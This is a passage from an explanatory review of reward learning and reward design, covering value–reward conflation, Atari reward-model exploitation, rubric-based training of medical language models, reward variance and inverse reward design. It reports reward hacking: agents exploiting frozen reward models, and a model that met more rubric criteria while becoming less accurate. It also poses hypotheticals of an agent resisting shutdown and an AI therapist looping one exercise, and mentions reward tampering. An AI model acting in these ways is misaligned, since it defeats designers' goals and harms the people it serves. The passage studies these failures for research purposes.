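With ε at 1/100, this means any M above about 1.01. Even with ε at 1/2, M only needs to be at least 2.33, so a high degree of conflation can cause the failure when the goal is easy to revisit. The theorem assumes that people understand the environment perfectly and prefer the right behaviour. The harm comes from the learner's mistaken model of their choices.

The result is this strong because the clips are very short. Longer clips contain more reward relative to the value at the end, so the learner would recover some mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but their theorem doesn't cover it. They also doubt that a real learned reward would fit their definition, which requires the same blend in every state. The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state example.

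### Where else this could happen

For more complicated environments, the paper offers a conjecture. It suggests that two properties make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The closest thing to a real case is an experiment in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents learned from recordings of expert play and from a *reward model*, a neural network trained on comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. Normally the reward model kept learning from new comparisons as the agent improved. In one test, the researchers froze a reward model from a successful run and used it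 to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent learned to collect more and more of the model's reward while its game score collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues interpret what happened in Montezuma's Revenge as conflation. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key it needed to complete the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could complete the level only once, but there was no limit on how long it could stand on the rung. In Private Eye, the agent kept walking left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch them.

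These reward models rewarded being close to success, but probably not because of human beliefs. In most of the experiments, a program labelled the clips according to the game's true score. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and each game had only one run with human labels at the full schedule, so the frozen models were most likely trained on the program's labels. Ibarz and colleagues instead point to errors in timing. A reward model can be right about how many points a long stretch of play earns but wrong about exactly when they arrive, and in some games an agent can exploit that. In some runs, clips of expert play were also labelled as better than clips of the agent's early play, which may have led the models to reward steps that come before any points.

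The runs with human labels are better evidence that people reward means. The annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they didn't always do so. In Pong and Breakout, they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This might have helped in games that need a lot of exploration, but it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

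Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in those three games, although ordinary labelling mistakes explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. In most of the other games the results were similar, and in Beamrider the human labels did better, probably because the annotators gave good hints about means. Rewarding means is therefore risky, but it can sometimes improve results.

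Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. The first is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose patients to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and ask them to resist the compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from comparisons of transcripts might reward each short success because it is a step towards a cure. But the rewards stop when a cured patient stops coming, so the AI therapist could collect the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A provider would notice and correct this, but the AI therapist might then start repeating some other step.

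The second concerns an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. People usually worry that an agent will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off. With conflation, the goal of shutting down could itself cause the resistance. If the agent gets some reward for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking such steps and never finish, since finishing would end the rewards.

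### Why not call it shaping?

A reward that reflects the value people attach to states that lead to success may not guide the agent along the route a person would take, as the three-state example shows. Such a conflated reward differs from potential-based shaping. Shaping rewards a *change* in value, so an agent that stays in the same state gets nothing extra, whereas a conflated reward gives the agent the value itself on every step it spends there.

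Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study a case in which the reply is nearly right. People judge by regret and the learner assumes summed reward. What it learns is then the *optimal advantage*,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q* is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving perfectly afterwards. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. If the agent uses the exact advantage as its reward, the highest return it can get from any state is 0, and it gets this only by always choosing a best action. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

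The next table shows the three-state example with different rewards, again with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, and with the value of the waiting state set to 0.

| What the agent receives | Average for staying in the intermediate state | Average for always choosing Move |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.19 |
| Value of its current state | 18.63 | 0.38 |
| True reward plus change in value | −1 | 0.19 |
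| Exact optimal advantage | −1.19 | 0 |

Only the reward based on the value of the current state makes staying attractive. The last two rows differ by the same amount for both policies because the advantage here equals the shaped reward minus the best long-run average.

An exact advantage also makes learning easier, because the agent can tell which action is best from its immediate reward alone. In Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 small worlds, Q-learning was faster with the exact advantage than with the true reward, and a learned approximation also helped. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds some evidence from people. Researchers trained them to judge by regret, yet learning from their preferences with the summed-reward model still gave rewards that worked well. The paper suggests the advantage result as a possible explanation.

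But an approximate advantage can fail as a reward. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every learned number doesn't change which clip has the higher score, so the right constant can't be learned from the choices. In the corridor with a penalty of 1 per press, the exact advantage is 0 for Right, −1 for pressing Left against the wall in cell 1, and −2 for Left anywhere else. If the learned numbers are all 1.1 too high, Right still has the highest number in every cell. But the robot can now press Left against the wall forever and collect 0.1 each time, so without discounting, its best policy never reaches the charger. If the numbers are too low, an agent may instead rush to end an episode that it should continue.

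Knox and colleagues compared using the learned numbers as a reward for further training with using them directly to choose actions. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, the researchers correctly predicted which method would do better from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. One partial remedy was to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every further step earns 0, which brought the learned numbers closer to the right level. The researchers recommend using the numbers directly to choose actions, which avoids the problem with the constant. However, the agent then does what the person believes is best, so it also copies any false beliefs the person has about the environment.

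Even an exact advantage is safe to use as a reward only in the environment where people made their judgements. The corridor robot's reward was the exact optimal advantage for the old wiring, and it stopped the robot from charging once the engineer had swapped the buttons.

### Errors other than conflation

A designer who removed all value from the reward could still get it wrong in other ways. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about what the designer wants a fixed reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. After the designer fixes the reward, the agent learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

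They define catastrophe by comparison with two agents that know nothing about the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world completely, and almost all such rearrangements would be bad for people. A result is catastrophic if its true reward is below V†, a threshold chosen between the true rewards these two robots would get.

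Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information that a safe reward must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, v)

Here p is the average probability, across the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this average is highest. The number v is the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. The factor 1/p appears because most good outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer's reward has to identify many alternatives.

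For example, suppose V† is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits and the limit is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. The paper gets far larger totals for a coding agent whose outcomes are complete records of its future work. It suggests that specifying one such outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. The theorem therefore shows what the requirement depends on, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether it is prohibitive in practice.

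The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the coding agent's reward would still need a very large amount of information. Real preferences probably have much more structure than this, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A reward could therefore need far less information than the theorem implies.

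The same paper proves that a less capable agent can do better than an uninformed policy even when its reward contains very little information. In the proof, a penalty keeps the agent close to policies that were already harmless. The three-state example fits this pattern, because the agent chose well with a discount factor of 0.95 and badly with 0.96.

Limiting an agent's capability also limits its usefulness, so Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward while the agent acts, based on people's responses to what it does. The Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues partly support this. Exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model, because annotators could no longer mark down a trick once the agent began to use it often. The remedy depends on people recognising the trick in a short clip before it has done serious harm, which is much easier in an Atari game than on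 a power grid.

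## What knowledge do the rewards that train language models carry?

The reward models in the Atari experiments learned from comparisons between short clips. Developers of language models use the same method, except that people compare written responses. The agent is the language model, its state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, and its action is the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. An episode is one complete response, and the reward usually arrives at the end. The reward may come from a reward model, a list of written criteria or a program that checks the answer, and these sources carry quite different knowledge.

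### What a reward model takes from pretraining and from raters

A reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers replace its last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single score for a whole response. They then train it on pairs of responses, with the usual formula for comparisons, so that the response people preferred gets the higher score. After that, the language model learns by policy gradient to maximise

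average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

The second term penalises the model for drifting from how it wrote before, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers can also use a finished reward model to train other language models. Many reward models are public, so a developer can download one and skip the first stage.

A reward model also carries biases from the pretraining of the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. They scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model had given its highest scores to variations of "Love", and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom",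 although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The new study found this pattern across 54 versions of the question, with Llama-based models scoring words about individual success higher and Gemma-based ones scoring words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

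Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and one public pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000. That pair's training method was designed to preserve the model's ability to write text, which may have preserved the bias too. The main experiments cover one-word answers and a few kinds of value, so they don't show how much the bias affects a model trained on such a reward. Still, they show that a reward can hold content that nobody chose to put there, such as a preference for freedom over love. No test selected that preference in the way that the search in Boxes selected rewards that led to more meals.

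Raters contribute their preferences, along with any beliefs about how to satisfy them that affect their choices. But raters can disagree. Suppose three raters rank summaries A, B and C from best to worst, the first as ABC, the second as BCA and the third as CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A reward model trained on these choices would give all three summaries the same score, so its scores would not show that every rater had a clear favourite.

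### Rubrics, and a case where the score rose and quality fell

For open-ended questions, many developers now replace the single judgement with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Another language model, the checker, decides whether a response meets each one:

reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / (sum of all weights)

For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 3 points for the right dose of medicine, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for avoiding unnecessary drugs. A response that leaves out only the advice about the doctor would get 4/6, or 0.67. Knowledge in a rubric is easier to inspect than knowledge in a network's weights, but it may still be incomplete.

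Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions. Their stronger checker agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of the criteria. After training, the panel compared the model's responses with those of the original. When the judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated particular qualities on a seven-point scale:

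| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, and only 8.6% was on being correct or leaving things out. Responses went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for what to contain to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. Responses also grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric's author who can list the facts in a good answer still can't list every way an answer could go wrong. The presence of those facts may reliably indicate quality in ordinary answers, but stop doing so once a model is trained to include them.

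With a weaker checker, all three judges rejected a growing share of the newly credited criteria as training went on, from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. On a separate medical test, the score of the model trained with this checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger checker kept improving. So a better checker reduces mistaken credit, but it can't add penalties that the rubric leaves out.

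The judges were language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. The link between the rubrics' imbalance and the loss of quality is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics. Some newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. Repair seems the better remedy for the medical case, because hiding criteria can't add a missing penalty.

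### Rewarding the answer or the steps

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. This *outcome reward* specifies only the task. A *process reward* scores each step of the reasoning, usually with a reward model trained on labelled steps, so it carries assumptions about how people solve such problems. A valid but unusual method could get a low score because the training examples didn't include it.

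*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome rewards and process rewards. An outcome reward is reliable if the checker is, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. A process reward does, but the model that produces it can be biased or exploited. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Lightman and colleagues found process rewards highly effective for mathematical reasoning. It also warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

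The exact form of the reward matters as well. The textbook gives

rₜ = log q(step t is correct)

where q is the estimated probability, given the problem and the solution so far. The logarithm is negative unless q is 1, so the sum over a solution is the log of the estimated probability that every step is correct. Suppose a model writes three real steps, each with q at 0.9, and could pad them with seven harmless remarks, each with q at 0.99. The padding lowers the total from −0.32 to −0.39. If the reward were q itself, the padding would raise the total from 2.7 to 9.63. This is the same flaw as in the plain bonus for forward moves, and it fits a warning in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) that feedback on steps can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something limits the whole response.

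*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes a more favourable view of process rewards. It rates them as harder to exploit than outcome rewards and treats them as potential-based shaping, with the share of valid steps as the potential. But such shaping must reward the change in potential at each step, and the potential must return to 0 when the response ends, so rewarding each step's score directly doesn't qualify. Even a correct version can help only an algorithm that credits each step separately, because it doesn't change how complete responses compare.

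### Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

Developers can train a language model on a set of comparisons in two ways. The standard direct method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the preferred responses more probable without a separate reward model. The indirect method first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then has the language model write new responses and learn from their scores. The indirect method usually works better, even though its reward model learned from the same comparisons and so can't add information about what people want.

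To explain this, Swamy and colleagues first proved that the two routes should end at the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions. They then compared the routes using the same language models, starting point, human comparisons of summaries and training algorithm. For the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

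Their explanation is that checking a summary is easier than writing one. In a maze, for example, a program can learn the reward just by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall. To learn the policy directly, it needs enough examples to find the right direction in every cell. If the reward model learns a simple rule, later training has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

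Several results support this explanation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so more practice alone doesn't explain the advantage. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that the rule was simple. The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear when checking is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this. With two-word summaries, adding the reward-model stage after DPO gained about one point at most. It gained nothing when the score was the overlap with a reference summary, because a program that contains enough information about the reference to compute that score could also write the reference out.

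They present this as the explanation with the least evidence against it, not as proven. Their evidence comes mainly from one summarising task with fairly small models, and they expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of the reasoning. A model trained by the direct route can itself serve as a reward model, scoring a response by how much more probable it makes that response than the starting model did. These *implicit* reward models often rank responses less accurately than ordinary ones. If this were because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, they should fail on tasks where writing is much harder than recognising. The researchers tested this with loops that visit every point in a network once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit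 reward model ranked unseen pairs of loops with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary one, even though it couldn't produce a single correct loop.

They argue that implicit reward models depend too much on exact wording, so raising the score of one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase. In their tests, these models did worse than separate reward models on paraphrases and translations, but as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. The 10-to-12-point advantage still stands, but part of it may come from how a separate reward model represents responses, rather than from the reward being simpler than the policy.

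Even a perfect reward may be hard to learn from. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gave a model with three billion parameters the task of diagnosing faults in AI training jobs, which a program could grade exactly:

| Training | Score on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Reward only | 0.325 |
| Imitating 1,200 correct answers | 0.828 |
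| Imitation, then reward | 0.830 |

The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing. This was the case for most of the mistakes that remained after imitation, because the model tended to miss the same part of a question every time. The comparison favours imitation, since the demonstrations were perfect and the reward training lasted only 60 steps. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), where the demonstrations came from another model, reward training did better than imitation. Training with a 20-billion-parameter checker scored 84.2 on an instruction-following test, against 81.9 for imitating a model six times larger.

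The advantage of checking also depends on the checker. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model wrote problems for training another model. The trained model's score on a set of reasoning tasks rose by about 14% when the first model also wrote programs to check solutions, compared with 4% when it wrote the answers. But a third version that used code in a different way also gained about 14%, so the benefit may come from code as much as from checking. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which applies the idea to open-ended writing, the trained model beat its original version 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained nothing from learning to judge its own answers, but a much larger judge helped it.

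### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Developers usually rate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy leaves out the size of the differences between scores, which policy gradient training depends on. Suppose a language model tends to write three responses to a prompt. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the responses in the same order, but the second model's differences are fifty times smaller.

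The researchers measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the responses that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time rises tenfold. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than one would raise the variance without adding any information, so the experiments first put all rewards on the same scale.

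In those experiments, a high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward, because repeatedly asking people would have been too expensive. The researchers trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses by other models. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards:

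| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the learner's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from six reward models, but their order matches the theory.

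For the first few passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This resembles the results with limited agents, where a reward that differed from the designer's goal helped an agent that had little time to learn. Both kinds of reward have a drawback if training continues. With the reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, as the language model exploited the reward model's mistakes.

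The best reward model also depends on which language model is learning. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to excellent tables and another only to excellent prose. A language model that almost never writes tables gets nearly identical scores from the first, so it learns very little from it, but it can learn quickly from the second. Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. They also tested four public reward models on several language models, and found that different language models gained the most true reward from different reward models. The reward model with the highest variance didn't raise the true reward most, because it was inaccurate.

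A public ranking of reward models is therefore a poor guide to which one to reuse. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that judges trained on the learner's own responses worked better than judges trained on responses from either a weaker or a stronger model. So a reward model can transfer task knowledge to a new learner, but it is most useful for distinguishing between the kinds of response it was trained on.

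### Reward functions that language models write

A language model can also write the reward function, as a short program. The best-known example is Eureka, from 2023. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a language model received a simulator's source code and a task description, and wrote several candidate rewards. After agents had trained on them, the model read a summary of the training statistics and improved the best candidate. The final rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52% according to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026). But Eureka still needed a person to define success, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls a serious limit.

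This kind of search passes reward programs and feedback on their results from one round to the next, but not trained policies. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) built its own version of Eureka for comparison, which restarted the policy from scratch for every candidate. Eureka builds each round on the one before, so it can lose a good reward if the next round goes badly. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the five best programs from all rounds for the language model to draw on.

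The comparison between R²E and Eureka used six simulated robots, with the same language model writing the rewards. On the scale used, 0 is the result of rewarding only success and 1 is the result of the simulator's original human-written reward. R²E averaged 2.49 and Eureka 1.46. One task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, raised both averages considerably because the human-written reward did badly there, and R²E scored about eight times higher than it. Without that task, the averages are 1.36 and 1.13, so R²E still leads and both methods still beat the human-written rewards, but by much less.

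These scores come from the tasks the language model wrote the rewards for. There is less evidence on whether the rewards transfer. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) reused a reward for walking on flat ground, unchanged, in other settings. Performance fell moderately on rough ground and rose slightly for a simulated body with an injury. This is a fairly easy test, because a reward for walking mostly concerns facts that hold in all these settings, such as that the body should stay upright and move forward.

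Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, looked for a more general way to compute rewards. As in AIRL, a classifier compares the expert's moves with the agent's, and a formula turns its output into a reward. They used a language model to evolve the formula on a small version of Space Invaders. The evolved formula outperformed human-designed formulas on other games and on simulated robots, and it also worked with a different learning algorithm. It transfers widely because it contains nothing about any particular task, and the classifier learns what is specific to each task from the expert's demonstrations.

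*RESET* (2026) tested transfer between real robot designs, using programs that control the robots directly. The researchers gave three new robots the simulated worlds and tests of success that they had prepared for another robot. For one of the new robots, a humanoid, 87% of the skills were written from scratch, and it still succeeded 77% of the time on average. In a further experiment on two tasks, two of the robots received only the worlds and the tests of success, without the first robot's notes or its breakdown of each task. They did about as well as they had with them, with success rates between 74% and 94%.

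## How should designers use and interpret a reward that carries knowledge?

Suppose a cleaning robot in a railway station gets a true reward of 1 for each piece of litter it puts in a bin. The bins are far apart, and an untrained robot rarely reaches one while holding litter, so the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each piece the robot picks up. In the test hall, the gripper can release litter only over a bin, so every piece the robot picks up ends up in one, and the robot learns quickly. Later the station fits a new gripper that can release litter anywhere.

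The bonus for picking up litter encodes the fact that litter has to leave the floor before it can reach a bin. But a robot that receives only the total reward can't tell which part is the goal and which part is a hint about how to reach it. The designer could treat the written reward as the goal itself, as evidence about the goal, or as a teaching signal, and each choice leads the robot to behave differently.

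### How people write rewards

Rewards like this one usually come from trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers contacted the teams behind published self-driving agents, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

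Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. The participants, mostly graduate students with training in reinforcement learning, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a version of Hungry-Thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true reward was 1 for each step on which the agent wasn't hungry, and every available algorithm could learn from that alone. Even so, 97% of the participants added hints to the reward.

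The best policy under the final reward was correct in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The main cause of the mistakes was that people rated each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) reasoned like this, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a check that could catch such mistakes. It compares a person's preferences between whole patterns of behaviour with those the reward implies, so its reliability depends on the preferences the person gives.

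A reward designed by trial and error can also end up suited only to the learner it was tested on. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how much true reward the agents collected. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards written by the participants, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, DDQN, a variant of the Q-learning agent DQN, avoided hunger on about 139,000 of a million steps, while A2C avoided it on about 15,000.

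Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a strict test, since a single algorithm was enough to count against a participant. The study also used only one small world. Among the 107 rewards, both PPO and A2C did best with the true reward, so the hints did not help those two algorithms.

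### The reward as the goal

Suppose a robot with the new gripper takes 20 steps to pick up a piece of litter and carry it to a bin, which earns 1.2, or 0.06 per step. Dropping a piece and picking it up again takes two steps and earns 0.2, or 0.10 per step. If the robot takes its reward literally, its best policy is therefore to drop and pick up the same piece forever.

Sutton and Barto's advice to keep hints out of the reward makes most sense on this reading. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto break this rule in their own textbook by adding an exploration bonus to the Dyna-Q+ agent. A designer could still use a potential to reward holding litter, since the robot would lose as much by letting go of the litter as it had gained by picking it up. Any other hint has to be harmless in every hall and with every gripper, including ones nobody has built yet.

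### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes only that the reward works in the situations the designer had in mind. Singh and colleagues had asked which reward a designer should give to a limited agent. Inverse reward design instead treats the designer as limited, and uses the written reward to infer what the designer probably wanted.

Let w̃ be the written reward and w a candidate for the true one, each a list of weights on features such as "litter picked up". The method assumes that a designer who wants w writes w̃ with a probability proportional to

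exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ records how much of each feature the robot produces when it follows w̃ in the training environment, so w·φ̃ is what that behaviour is worth under w. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees the written reward, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

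Dividing by Z(w) prevents the method from favouring candidate rewards that give every behaviour a high score. Suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that makes the robot clean and one that makes it stand still, and wrote the first. Let β be 2. If the designer values cleaning at 1 and standing still at 0, the chance of writing the first reward is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If the designer values both at 1, the chance is 0.5. If the robot starts with equal odds on these two cases, it should therefore put a probability of 0.64 on the designer valuing cleaning more than standing still.

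In the test hall, the number of pieces picked up always equals the number that reach a bin. The evidence therefore depends only on the sum of the two weights, and can't distinguish between the candidates in this table:

| Weight on picking up | Weight on binning | Carry to the bin, per step | Drop and pick up, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0 |
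| −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.06 | −0.15 |

The robot also needs a cautious way to act on this uncertainty, because if it averaged the four candidate rewards, dropping litter would score about 0.14 and still win. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan whose worst-case reward is highest. Carrying litter to the bin is worth 0.06 under every candidate, while dropping it could be worth −0.15, so the robot uses the bin.

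Inverse Reward Design tested its method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. The written reward gave 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no value for lava. A robot that took this reward literally drove into lava much more often than one that treated it as evidence of what the designer wanted. Both robots did worse when the designer's software first labelled each cell as target, dirt or grass. The literal robot did worse because the software could label lava as a target. The other robot had a harder inference because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on those labels and not directly on the 50 numbers.

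In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but one later identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

Caution also makes the robot miss opportunities. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava, and the station robot might leave a new kind of litter on the floor. They suggest that the robot ask the designer instead. The method also requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward, and it can't find the true reward if no combination of its features expresses that reward.

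These experiments used no rewards written by people, but the results of Booth and colleagues partly support the central assumption, because most participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and many failed in the hard ones. The results also show a weakness in the method, which treats a designer's errors as random, whereas the participants tended to make the same error of rating situations one by one. And 17% of the final rewards failed even in the easy layouts, so inference from those rewards would start from bad behaviour.

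Later work tries to get better evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common goal from all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead looks for environments that would expose a mistake, so the designer can revise the reward. With a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked hardest. One of the most revealing environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

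De Font-Reaulx's evidential account for animals applies to each reward as it arrives, rather than to the function a designer wrote. The agent has a fixed target that it can't observe, and each reward is evidence about that target, like a reading from an instrument. Under standard assumptions, ordinary value learning still converges on the right values if the readings are correct on average. It fails if they are systematically wrong, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. A camera that miscounts litter at random therefore does little harm, but the pickup bonus is a systematic error, because picking up litter has no value in itself. The robot could correct for this error only if it knew that the bonus was a hint.

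An agent that treats reward as evidence also has no reason to tamper with the signal. De Font-Reaulx compares a reward produced by tampering to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

### The reward as a teaching signal

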